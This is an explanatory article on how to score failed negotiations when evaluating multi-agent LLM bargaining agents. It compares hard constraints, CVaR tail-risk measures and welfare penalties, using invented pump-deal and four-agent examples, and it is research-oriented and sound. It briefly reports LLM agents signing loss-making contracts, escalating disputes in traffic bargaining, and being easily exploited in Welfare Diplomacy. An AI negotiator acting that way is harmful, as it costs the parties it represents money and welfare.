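# Conflict avoidance as a constraint, a tail-risk measure or a term in a welfare score when evaluating multi-agent AI

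## What is a bargaining breakdown, and why does its scoring matter?

A *bargaining breakdown* occurs when parties who differ over the terms of an agreement fail to reach one, although some agreement would have left them all better off. It can be anything from a buyer walking away to a war. Economists and political scientists have studied such failures among people, firms and states for decades. Companies have now begun to let software agents built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) negotiate on their behalf. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions Walmart, which uses such agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and Boeing and BP, whose procurement negotiations run through similar services. Anyone who tests these agents must decide how much a failed negotiation should count against the successful ones, and that decision can change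 which agent looks best.

### A deal that fell through

Suppose a manufacturer needs a batch of pumps, which it can buy from its usual source for $100,000. Another supplier has the same pumps in stock and could sell them to a different customer for $70,000. Each company uses an AI agent to negotiate. Any price between $70,000 and $100,000 would leave both companies better off than no deal. But the manufacturer's agent never offers more than $80,000, the supplier's agent never asks for less than $90,000, and the session ends without a deal after ten rounds. Together, the two companies are $30,000 worse off than if they had agreed on a price in that range.

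In bargaining theory, the *disagreement point* is what each party receives if they reach no agreement. Here, the manufacturer would buy elsewhere for $100,000 and the supplier would sell elsewhere for $70,000, and these outcomes count as a gain of zero. The *surplus* is the gain an agreement creates over the disagreement point, in this case $30,000. The price only determines how the parties divide the surplus, so at $80,000 the manufacturer gets $20,000 of it and the supplier gets $10,000.

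An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no party can gain without another losing, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such outcomes. Every price in the range lies on the frontier, even a very lopsided one, because changing the price helps one company and hurts the other. If the agents settle on $85,000 but add express delivery, which neither company needs and which costs each of them $1,000, the deal lies off the frontier. Both companies would gain from removing the delivery clause, but each is still $14,000 better off than it would be without a deal.

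If the manufacturer's usual source had charged only $60,000, no price would have suited both sides, and an agent that walked away would have acted correctly. An encounter is *feasible* if at least one agreement benefits every party, and a breakdown is a feasible encounter that ends without an agreement. An older paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, uses "conflict situation" for an encounter where no deal is acceptable to both agents, which is not a breakdown. An evaluator who treats the two as the same will penalise agents for refusing bad deals. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for LLM agents, separately measures how often agents recognise that no deal is possible and decline, as a share of the encounters where that is the case.

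Agents can also make the opposite error and sign a deal they should have refused. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents representing a buyer and a seller. The weakest of their three tiers of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never did. A low count of breakdowns is therefore not a good sign by itself, because an agent can avoid breakdowns by signing whatever the other side proposes.

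### Why bargaining has no obvious score

The pump negotiation is a *mixed-motive setting*, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree (both want a contract) and partly conflict (over the price). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places such settings in the broad middle between games of pure common interest and games of pure conflict. Bargaining cannot break down at either extreme. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, no agreement could help both players because one side's gain is the other's loss. Players with purely common interests have no terms to haggle over, but they can still fail to coordinate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations,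 although both had the same aim. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and distinguish it from conflict.

Most situations are mixed, or at least contain some common interest. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority leave some room for cooperation. Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless paid a good deal of attention to games of pure conflict. By Dafoe and colleagues' count, studies of such games receive roughly 10–15% of the field's citations to multi-agent work, compared with 2% in economics. Baumann (2022) suggests in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that researchers study these games partly because they are easy to score, since one only has to check whether the AI beat its opponent.

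Bargaining is harder to score. If the manufacturer's agent buys pumps for $72,000 once and then fails to close the next three feasible deals, its score depends on how those failures are counted. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests LLM agents on running an online business, ranks negotiating skill by the share of the bargaining range that an agent keeps in the deals it closes. It also records the agreement rate, because the ranking measure alone would reward an agent for taking one excellent deal and abandoning the rest. The agents that kept the most per deal were also the ones that occasionally held out until a session collapsed. *TERMS-Bench* shows the opposite problem, a high agreement rate with less surplus captured. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest agreement rate of the 13 models tested, 99.9%, but scored only 0.522 for surplus captured, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.694 with an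 agreement rate of at least 97%.

### How often and how badly

The *breakdown rate* is the share of feasible encounters that end in breakdown. The *breakdown cost* is how much welfare a breakdown destroys. When the two pump companies walk away, they forgo $30,000. If the quarrel instead ends in court and each company spends $200,000 on lawyers, the disagreement point is a loss of $200,000 for each, and the breakdown leaves the pair $430,000 worse off than an agreement would have. Over a hundred feasible encounters, an agent that walks away from five has a breakdown rate of 5% and destroys $150,000, while an agent that breaks down once but lands in court has a rate of 1% and destroys $430,000.

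Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that isolates the losses from fighting. Two countries claim a territory. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, the first country has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 on average to the first country and 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can run it once to decide who gets the territory, which is worth 60 on average to the first country and 40 to the second. The chances of winning are the same either way, so the total gain of 40 comes entirely from avoiding the losses of war.

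Current experiments with language models mostly produce milder losses, some of which don't appear in a breakdown rate. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus when delay was ignored. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. If each round of delay reduces the amount left to share, their slowness loses 21–34% of that surplus, and a count of breakdowns would miss this loss entirely. Liang and Xu treat the delay penalty as a stress test, so the size of the loss depends on an assumption about the value of time.

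An evaluator who counts only breakdowns will also overlook near misses, in which talks escalate but still end in agreement. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) describes LLM agents that bargain with one another in traffic. Their exchanges escalated in every trial that broke down and in 2.7% of the trials that ended in agreement.

### What counts as a failure

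For Dafoe and colleagues, a problem of cooperation is one in which agents have opportunities to improve their *joint welfare* but cannot easily do so. They think that for any given situation and set of agents the problem is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". By this standard, the failed pump deal is a loss of $30,000 and the pointless delivery clause is a loss of $2,000. Both losses are measured on the same scale, and a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for either.

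Baumann's discussion of bargaining gives some reason to doubt this. If joint welfare is the sum of the parties' gains, every price for the pumps is equally good. If it is the product of their gains, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises, the even split at $85,000 is best. Maximising the sum can also leave one party worse off than it would be without a deal, and agents may fail to agree because they hold different notions of fairness. An evaluator therefore has to choose a formula for joint welfare before scoring anything.

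Hammond and colleagues avoid that choice by using *conflict* for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that everyone could have done better at once. They acknowledge in a footnote that others use the word more narrowly. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits as well as the exhaustion of a shared fishery. One of their low-stakes examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Baumann similarly recommends convergence to a Pareto-optimal outcome as a key goal for learning algorithms, because it rules out missed "easy wins" and is weak enough to be realistic in many settings.

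The definition does not account for how much is lost or how the gains are divided. The delivery clause and the court case both fail, regardless of the size of the loss. A price of $99,000 for the pumps passes, although the supplier takes nearly everything. Where the parties cannot compensate one another with money, an efficient outcome that gives almost everything to one side can even produce less total welfare than a slightly wasteful one that serves both.

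Clifton's agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, sets a different threshold for bargaining breakdown. It addresses "potentially-catastrophic inefficiencies" between actors equipped with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These inefficiencies include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Clifton argues that the losses from inefficient bargaining may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties. What he calls a peaceful bargaining strategy must not lead to destructive conflict, and rational agents must prefer it to a strategy that does, but it need not find the best deal.

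This narrowness is deliberate. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict alone should be easier than also securing everything else people want. The center also raises two objections to its own argument. The best way to prevent catastrophe may be to work on the more general problem of cooperation, and it may be harder to prevent conflict between systems that already have the wrong goals than to get the goals right in the first place. The center's *Research Overview* describes the 2020 agenda as still influential and lists current work on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

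The pump negotiation shows how far apart the standards lie. Joint welfare here is the plain sum of the two companies' gains and losses.

| Outcome | Manufacturer | Supplier | Joint welfare | Conflict (off the Pareto frontier)? | Potentially catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $85,000 | +$15,000 | +$15,000 | +$30,000 | No | No |
| Deal at $99,000 | +$1,000 | +$29,000 | +$30,000 | No | No |
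| Deal at $85,000 with pointless delivery | +$14,000 | +$14,000 | +$28,000 | Yes | No |
| Both walk away | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes | No |
| Court case | −$200,000 | −$200,000 | −$400,000 | Yes | No: destructive, but far too small |

The deal with the delivery clause counts as conflict for Hammond and colleagues but is of almost no concern to Clifton. Their definitions serve different purposes and don't come from rival schools. Clifton is also a co-author of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published it, was inspired by the paper by Dafoe and colleagues. A taxonomy of everything that can go wrong between agents needs a wide definition of conflict, whereas a research group that wants to avert the worst outcomes needs a narrow one, so an evaluator who adopts either definition also adopts its purpose.

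### Training an agent and judging it

A developer can use a scoring rule to set the rewards an agent learns from during training, and an evaluator can use it to judge the finished agent. A rule that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other.

Baumann added a "planning agent" to games in which learning agents would otherwise tend to end up defecting on one another. The planner watched their moves and handed out extra rewards and punishments. The learners adapted to the total, but Baumann judged the outcome by their ordinary rewards alone, since a generous planner could otherwise raise the score without changing anyone's behaviour. He also switched the planner off after 4,000 rounds and let the learners continue for another 4,000. Cooperation held in some games but needed continued intervention in others, a difference that only a test without the extra rewards could reveal.

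An agent's instructions can also differ from the measure used to evaluate it. Liang and Xu distinguish a company's real cost of delay from the patience written into its agent's prompt. Prompted patience accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the surplus was divided, and the most profitable setting depended on the agent's role and the model. A company that gives its agent its real cost of delay may therefore get less than it could.

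Results also depend on which partners an agent is tested with. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports on LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how an opponent will learn. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, LOLA agents from separate training runs often reached results that both could have improved on. An evaluator who paired each agent only with its training partner could easily have missed the problem.

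Three rules for scoring breakdown are open to a developer or an evaluator:

- A *hard constraint* sets a limit on breakdown that an agent must meet before anything else about it enters the comparison, so that no gain on other deals can buy off an excess.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages the outcomes in the worst fraction of cases, and it runs, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) sets out, from the very worst outcome when that fraction shrinks to zero to the ordinary average when it takes in every case.
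- A *welfare score* combines the parties' payoffs into one number and subtracts something for each breakdown, so that enough surplus elsewhere can outweigh it.

Few studies, if any, compare all three on the same bargaining agents. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) comes fairly close. Its system first enforces conditions that a proposed deal must satisfy, then steers towards higher welfare with a weight that the experimenters raised from 0 to 0.4. Within the range where the conditions take priority, every proposal still left each party at least as well off as it would be without a deal. Welfare rose by 2.1% on synthetic negotiations and by 3.0% on CaSiNo, a set of negotiation dialogues, but hardly at all on a third data set. A constraint and a welfare term can evidently work together in one system, but the constraints here determine which deals are acceptable, not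 how often the talks may fail.

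## How can three scoring rules pick different agents from the same results?

Suppose an evaluator has tested four agents, P, Q, R and S, on the same 1,000 feasible encounters with the same partners. The agents and figures are invented. Welfare is measured for the parties jointly, in arbitrary units, and is zero when both sides walk away unharmed. When talks with P, Q or S break down, the conflict escalates and joint welfare falls to −90. Talks with R break down most often, but R always walks away, which leaves welfare at zero. For simplicity, all of an agent's agreements are worth the same, and the evaluator knows the exact breakdown rates.

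| Agent | Welfare on agreement | Breakdowns per 1,000 encounters | Welfare on breakdown | Breakdown cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20 (2%) | −90 | 100 |
| Q | 9 | 8 (0.8%) | −90 | 99 |
| R | 8 | 40 (4%) | 0 | 8 |
| S | 7 | 4 (0.4%) | −90 | 97 |

The breakdown cost is the difference between the two welfare figures, so it includes the value of the agreement the parties missed. Each of the four agents ranks first under some reasonable way of scoring these results.

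| Scoring rule | P | Q | R | S | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average welfare, breakdown scored as zero | 9.8 | 8.928 | 7.68 | 6.972 | P |
| Average welfare, breakdown charged at its true cost | 8.0 | 8.208 | 7.68 | 6.612 | Q |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | −30 | −6.84 | 1.6 | −0.76 | R |
| Breakdown rate of at most 0.5%, then average welfare | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit | 6.612 | S |

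### Charging for each breakdown

Write g for an agent's welfare on agreement, b for its welfare on breakdown and p for its breakdown rate. Under a welfare score with penalty weight λ, the evaluator chooses the agent with the highest value of

(1 − p)g − λp.

If λ is zero, a failed negotiation scores zero. P then earns 10 in 98% of its encounters, and its average of 9.8 is the highest. Several benchmarks for LLM negotiators score failure this way. In *MASTraceBench* (2026), two multi-agent systems divide a collection of items without knowing how the other values them, and both receive zero if they reach no agreement. *TERMS-Bench* also gives an agent zero for a disagreement, but a negative score for a deal beyond the agent's own price limit, so the agent scores better by walking away than by accepting such a deal. Zero is correct in these games because nothing further happens when talks fail,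 but it is wrong for P because P's failed negotiations end in a fight.

To charge the true cost, the evaluator sets λ at 90 for P, Q and S and at zero for R. The score is then simply expected welfare:

E[W] = (1 − p)g + pb.

Q now leads. Over 1,000 encounters, P would produce 10,000 units of welfare and Q would produce 9,000 if no talks failed. P's 20 breakdowns reduce welfare by 100 units each, or 2,000 in all, while Q's eight reduce it by 99 each, or 792. That leaves P with 8,000 and Q with 8,208. S's four breakdowns reduce welfare by only 388 units, 404 less than Q's, but S gives up 2,000 units relative to Q by reaching poorer agreements. An average lets gains on ordinary deals offset breakdowns, and Q's gains over S more than offset its four additional breakdowns.

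Q's lead over P is small. If a fight left the parties at −70 instead of −90, P would win by 8.4 to 8.368, and the two would tie at about −73. An evaluator who uses this rule therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how bad a breakdown would be.

Benchmark designers may set the penalty for failure for reasons other than the harm it does. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) presents AgenticPay, a test of LLM agents that trade as buyers and sellers. Its main score rewards good deals, adds a bonus for reaching any deal, discounts deals that take longer and applies a "moderate" penalty for failure. The penalty's stated aim is "to discourage deadlock without inducing excessive risk aversion". Choosing a penalty for its effect on agents' behaviour is sensible in training, but an evaluator can't infer from it how much harm a failure does.

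Applying the same penalty to every failure is also a problem when failures differ in harm. If the evaluator gave R the same penalty of 90 as the others, R's score would drop from 7.68 to 4.08, even though none of its breakdowns hurts anyone.

### Setting a limit first

As a formula, a hard constraint with a limit of δ on the breakdown rate is:

maximise E[W] subject to p ≤ δ.

This rule comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to train agents by reward without letting them do damage. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, in which an agent collects rewards and incurs costs. The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a threshold. If the cost is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is essentially the probability of failure. Counting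 breakdown as the failure gives the rule above.

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this constrained form as the main formalism for safe exploration, which means avoiding harm while an agent is still learning by trial and error. The results table in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later set of test environments that includes multi-agent tasks, applies the constraint to compare algorithms. It prints results that breach the cost limit in grey, however high their reward, and results that respect it in black, with the highest reward among the latter marked in green.

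With a limit of 0.5%, only S qualifies, so it is selected despite having the lowest expected welfare of the four agents. The same is true of any limit from 0.4% up to just under 0.8%, and below 0.4% no agent qualifies. A limit of 1% also admits Q, which is selected because its expected welfare is 8.208, against 6.612 for S. Looser limits still select Q, because it has the highest expected welfare of all four. Kushwaha and colleagues assume in their model that at least one course of behaviour meets the limit. An evaluator comparing finished agents can't assume this and may have to reject them all.

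An evaluator who uses a constraint still has to define welfare. A limit of 2% admits P, Q and S. Among these three, P scores highest if breakdown is scored as zero, but Q scores highest if the score includes breakdown's actual harm.

The limit does not depend on how bad a breakdown is. Suppose fights with S left the parties at −9,000 instead of −90. S's expected welfare would fall to about −29, far below that of the other three agents, but an evaluator using a limit of 0.5% would still select it. This is a serious weakness if the evaluator knows how bad breakdowns are. It is an advantage if their severity is very uncertain, as it may be for conflicts that have never happened, because the evaluator can count breakdowns without estimating their severity.

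Some benchmarks use frequency as the main score, not just as a limit. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reproduces a test in which six parties negotiate over a joint project. Its primary measure is the percentage of 20 games that end in an acceptable deal. In such a deal, two particular parties must each get their minimum score, and at most one of the others can fall short. If the four invented agents were ranked only by how often they agree, the order would be S, Q, P, R. Twenty games could hardly establish that order, because a single failure is already a rate of 5%.

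### Averaging the worst cases

To compute CVaR, the evaluator sorts an agent's 1,000 outcomes from worst to best and, if the tail fraction α is 5%, averages the lowest 50. P's lowest 50 are 20 fights at −90 and 30 agreements at 10, which total −1,500 and average −30. Q's are eight fights and 42 agreements, which average −6.84. S's are four fights and 46 agreements, which average −0.76. R's are 40 harmless walk-aways and ten agreements worth 8 each, which give the highest average, 1.6.

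Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, arrive at the measure by just this route, starting from the question of how much a portfolio of investments should be expected to lose in its worst cases. They call it expected shortfall. In Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, they show that expected shortfall and CVaR are two names for one quantity. People in finance usually report it as a loss, so that a high number is bad. For welfare the sign is reversed, and the definition is

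CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

Here q(u) is the *quantile* of the outcomes at u, which is the lowest welfare level that at least a fraction u of the outcomes fall at or below. The integral adds up the outcomes from the worst to the edge of the tail, and dividing by α turns the sum into an average.

For an agent with only two possible outcomes, the formula becomes very simple. If α is no larger than the breakdown rate, the tail contains nothing but breakdowns and CVaR equals b. If α is larger, then

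CVaR(α) = g − pc/α,

where c is the breakdown cost. Expected welfare is g − pc, so the only difference is that CVaR divides the expected loss from breakdown by the tail fraction. At α = 5%, that loss weighs 20 times as much as in the plain average. P's expected loss of 2 per encounter becomes 40, which wipes out its good deals.

The choice of α determines how much an agent can make up for breakdowns by doing well otherwise:

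| Tail fraction α | P | Q | R | S | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −90 | −70.2 | 0 | −31.8 | R |
| 5% | −30 | −6.84 | 1.6 | −0.76 | R |
| 25% | 2 | 5.83 | 6.72 | 5.45 | R |
| 50% | 6 | 7.42 | 7.36 | 6.22 | Q |
| 100% | 8.0 | 8.208 | 7.68 | 6.612 | Q |

Q's agreements are worth one unit more than R's, but its expected loss from breakdown is 0.472 higher (0.792 for Q and 0.32 for R). Q overtakes R when α exceeds 47.2%, because 0.472 divided by α is then less than one. Acerbi and Tasche prove that an agent's CVaR changes smoothly with α and never falls as α grows. A small change in α therefore cannot make a score jump, but it can change the winner if two agents' scores are close.

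*Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues, 2024) uses CVaR to plan the routes of several drones at once. It treats α as a level of risk tolerance, where α = 1 gives the plain average and is risk-neutral. At the other extreme, where only the worst outcome counts, P, Q and S all score −90, even though P gets into fights five times as often as S. CVaR depends on both the frequency and the severity of breakdown at values of α in between, but only on severity once α is small enough.

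### A shortcut that changes the winner

Many papers also describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way for costs, where the highest outcomes are the worst. Eldeeb and colleagues give both definitions, as does *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025), a paper on choosing between chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. The two definitions agree if outcomes vary continuously, but they can differ widely if many outcomes have the same value, as can easily happen in a negotiation test where every failure scores zero.

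Only 2% of P's outcomes are fights, so its 5% quantile is an agreement worth 10. Because none of P's outcomes is worth more than 10, the shortcut averages all of them and returns 8.0, the plain mean. The same happens with the other three agents, so an evaluator who believed they were using CVaR would choose Q, not R. Acerbi and Tasche's formula avoids this error by counting only as many of the tied outcomes as are needed to fill the tail.

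An evaluator could also look at the 5% quantile alone. This is the basis of *value at risk*, an older measure that banks adopted widely. Acerbi and Tasche object that it ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. All four agents break down in fewer than 5% of encounters, so their 5% quantiles are 10, 9, 8 and 7. This measure therefore selects P, the agent that causes the most fights.

Shabadi and Alur apply their risk measures to a separate record of violations, such as how close a drone came to an obstacle, which excludes task success. This is stricter than taking the CVaR of welfare, because gains can offset some of the losses in welfare even within the tail. For example, S's lowest 50 outcomes include 46 agreements, which raise the average from −90 to −0.76.

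### Limiting how often or limiting how much

A hard constraint can limit the expected loss from breakdown instead of its frequency. Expected loss is the breakdown rate multiplied by the loss per breakdown. It is 2.0 for P, 0.792 for Q, 0.32 for R and 0.388 for S. A limit of 0.4 admits R and S, and the evaluator picks R because its expected welfare is higher. R breaks down ten times as often as S, but loses about a twelfth as much each time. These figures measure loss from the missed agreement. If the evaluator measures it from the harmless outcome of zero instead, the expected losses of R and S are 0 and 0.36, so the same two agents pass and the evaluator still picks R.

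There is a good argument that R should beat S under any rule, because R has a higher CVaR at every tail fraction, including 100%, where CVaR is the mean. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) explains that this ordering is equivalent to *second-order stochastic dominance*, so anyone who prefers more welfare to less and does not like risk for its own sake should choose R. The 0.5% limit on the breakdown rate nevertheless selects S. To defend that choice, the evaluator would have to argue that a breakdown is bad in some way that the welfare figures leave out.

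This is possible. For example, someone left without a deal may turn to worse methods later, or a walk-away that was harmless in a test may do harm where the parties have no other supplier. But if the evaluator has any idea how large these effects are, it would be better to correct the welfare figures.

A limit on average harm can favour an option with a greater risk of catastrophe. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a car that can take two roads to its goal. A limit on average cost favours the first road because its average cost is lower, but that road also has a longer tail of very high costs and a greater chance of a cost above 10. It is the wrong choice if a cost above 10 is a catastrophe. In bargaining, an agent that caused a loss of 100,000 once in a million encounters would add only 0.1 to the expected loss and would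 easily pass the limit of 0.4.

Jung and colleagues therefore limit the probability that the cost exceeds a chosen threshold. Their constraint has two settings, the size of loss that counts as a failure and how often failures may happen. These settings can resolve the conflict between R and S. If only losses above 50 count, every fight with P, Q or S is a failure, but R never fails. A limit of 0.5% then admits R and S, as the limit on expected loss did, and R wins. The original limit selected S because it put a polite refusal and a destructive fight in the same category.

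CVaR can also be used as a limit rather than as the quantity to maximise. Jung and colleagues point out that this is stricter than a limit on probability with the same threshold, because if the worst 5% of costs average no more than the threshold, at most 5% of costs can exceed it. Only R would meet a requirement that the worst 5% of outcomes average at least zero. This requirement would guarantee that at most 5% of outcomes fall below zero, but it would not limit breakdowns, and R has the most of those.

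Jung and colleagues write that the better limit "depends on what we desire". They contrast an insurance company, which needs to know the average size of bad losses to set its premiums, with a maker of self-driving cars, which needs to guarantee a low probability of accidents. Someone evaluating bargaining agents could need either one.

### Single encounters and long runs

So far, the unit of evaluation has been a single encounter. Grouping encounters doesn't change an agent's average welfare per encounter, but it changes the agent's results under the constraint and the tail-risk measure.

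S breaks down in 0.4% of encounters, so it has a 33% chance of at least one breakdown in a run of 100 independent encounters. For Q the chance is 55%. To keep that chance below 0.5%, an agent would need a breakdown rate of about 0.005% per encounter, far lower than any of the four agents achieves. A developer who announces a limit of 0.5% should therefore say whether it applies to each encounter or to the whole run.

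*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, relates the two kinds of limit by assigning costs to safe and unsafe moments. Apart from a small correction for discounting, keeping the total cost at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe moments at or below δ, which means the probability of any unsafe moment is also at most δ. Keeping that probability at or below δ does not guarantee the same for the expected number. An agent that failed in all 100 encounters in one of every 200 runs would have a 0.5% chance of any breakdown in a given run, but it would average half a breakdown per run, which is more than S does.

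Grouping encounters also affects CVaR, because good luck in one encounter can offset bad luck in another. R's worst 5% of encounters average 1.6 when counted singly. If the evaluator instead sorts independent pairs of encounters by their combined welfare, most of the worst 5% of pairs consist of one walk-away and one agreement, and the average is 3.87 per encounter, even though R behaves the same way. Acerbi and Tasche prove that combining results in this way can never make CVaR worse than the sum of the separate CVaRs, a property that value at risk lacks.

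In long runs, the effect is large enough to change which agent wins. Over 10,000 independent encounters, luck largely averages out, and even the worst 5% of runs resemble an ordinary run. Q then scores roughly 8.0 per encounter and R 7.6, so CVaR with the cautious 5% tail fraction selects the same agent as the plain average. This depends on the breakdowns being independent. If a certain type of partner repeatedly provokes fights with Q, some runs will contain many fights and others none, and Q may lose its advantage.

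## Can a large enough penalty do the work of a constraint?

An evaluator who wants fewer breakdowns can set a limit on them, or keep a single welfare score and raise the penalty weight λ until agents that often break down can no longer score highest. Developers have a practical reason to prefer the penalty in training, since standard reinforcement learning maximises a single number. A higher penalty generally makes breakdowns rarer, but it may not select the same agent as a limit would. When several agents act independently, the best outcome under a limit can be one that no penalty produces.

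### Welfare formulas with a penalty built in

Some welfare scores penalise breakdown even if nobody has chosen a value for λ. Suppose the two pump companies negotiate ten times. Nine times they agree on $85,000, which gives each of them a gain of $15,000, and once they walk away with nothing. The damage to their score depends on the formula:

| Score (gains in thousands of dollars) | Ten agreements | Nine agreements and one breakdown |
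|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two gains, averaged | 30 | 27 |
| Product of the two gains, averaged | 225 | 202.5 |
| Product of the two average gains | 225 | 182.25 |
| Logarithm of the product, averaged | 5.42 | −∞ |

The sum falls by 3, which is the lost surplus of 30 spread over ten encounters. A breakdown makes the Nash product (the product of the two gains) zero, because neither company gains anything, but the other nine deals keep the average above zero. If an evaluator averages the logarithms of the Nash product instead, a single breakdown makes the average minus infinity, however many good deals there are, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The evaluator has therefore set a limit of zero on breakdowns, perhaps without noticing. This limit is cruder than an explicit one, because an agent whose negotiations break down once in a million encounters gets the same score as an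 agent that never reaches a deal. All four of the invented agents P, Q, R and S would score minus infinity.

A programmer can get rid of the infinity by adding a small number to each gain before taking the logarithm. But the size of this number then sets the penalty for a breakdown and can decide the ranking, which few people would expect of a technical fix. Suppose that the invented agents' agreements split the welfare evenly and that every breakdown counts as a gain of zero. P then has the highest average if the programmer adds 0.01, Q if the number is 0.000001, and S if it is 10⁻³⁰.

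The Nash product has another problem when breakdowns are destructive. If talks with P fail, the fight leaves the parties at −90, or −45 each. Every fight scores zero when measured from that disagreement point, however much damage it does. An agreement worth 5 to each party is a gain of 50 each from −45, so its product is 2,500. R's agreements are worth 4 to each party and its walk-aways are harmless, so their product is only 16. P's deals look better because failing to reach one is worse. Measuring all agents from zero does not help, because a fight then gives each party −45, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. The formula makes sense only if no party can fall below the baseline.

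### Welfare as a score and as a goal

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) used a Nash product to score language models at a board game. In standard Diplomacy, seven players fight over territories called supply centres until one wins, so no outcome is better for everyone than another. Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules so that bargaining could fail. Nobody wins, and each year a player earns a point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of military units. All the players can do well by disarming, but a player that disarms alone invites an attack.

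The paper defines the score as the product of the players' gains over their disagreement points, and sets all the disagreement points to zero in the experiments. This keeps the gains from being negative, but players do not get zero when diplomacy fails. In a simplified version of the game that Mukobi and colleagues analyse, players who stay armed until the last winter still earn points in the final round. A game in which diplomacy fails can therefore score above zero, while one in which six players prosper and the seventh earns nothing scores zero.

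Mukobi and colleagues also measured how easily other players could exploit an agent and how many supply centres changed hands through invasion. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both leading models at the time, achieved higher welfare than random play, and most of the agents did well by disarming together. But they were highly exploitable, which the product did not show. Their good scores therefore depended on playing against copies of themselves.

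A developer can also make welfare part of an agent's goal. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study agents that maximise their own payoff plus a multiple of everyone's total payoff. They also write this multiple as λ, but it is a weight on total welfare, not a penalty for breakdown. Their main theorem concerns selfish agents controlled through contracts, fines and bonuses. No such contract achieves the highest possible welfare if it cannot distinguish between situations that call for different actions and if, in some of those situations, selfish agents would not stick to the best joint action.

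The theorem's main assumption, that every available contract fails in this way in some situation, already contains much of this conclusion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply if contracts can cover every situation, or if they can impose unlimited payments that depend on the right outcome. The theorem is still a useful warning about penalties for breakdown. A contract that cannot depend on whether a deal was possible might fine both parties whenever talks end without one. A small fine may fail to prevent breakdowns in feasible encounters, while a large one pushes agents into loss-making deals in infeasible ones.

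Huang and colleagues simulated communities of LLM agents that share a limited resource. Agents that gave weight to others' welfare achieved higher collective gains than selfish agents under every type of contract tested, and were less likely to exhaust the resource. But selfish agents can exploit them unless there is some way to check whether a partner is cooperative.

### Turning a limit into a price

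A *Lagrangian* is the standard tool for replacing a limit with a penalty. Let π stand for a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and let W(π) and p(π) be its expected welfare and breakdown rate. The Lagrangian moves the limit p(π) ≤ δ into the score:

L(π, λ) = W(π) + λ(δ − p(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian L adds λ to a policy's score for each unit it stays below the limit and subtracts λ for each unit it exceeds it. For a fixed λ, λδ is the same for all policies, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest W − λp. Maximising the Lagrangian is therefore the same as maximising a welfare score with a penalty for each breakdown.

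For each λ, d(λ) is the highest value of L that any policy can reach. It is at least as high as the best welfare available under the limit, because the policy that achieves that welfare has p ≤ δ, so its bonus is zero or more and its L is at least as high as its welfare. Each d(λ) is therefore an upper bound on welfare under the limit, and the lowest of these bounds is called the dual value. The *duality gap* is the dual value minus the best welfare under the limit. If the gap is zero, the best policy under the limit is also one of the best policies under the right penalty.

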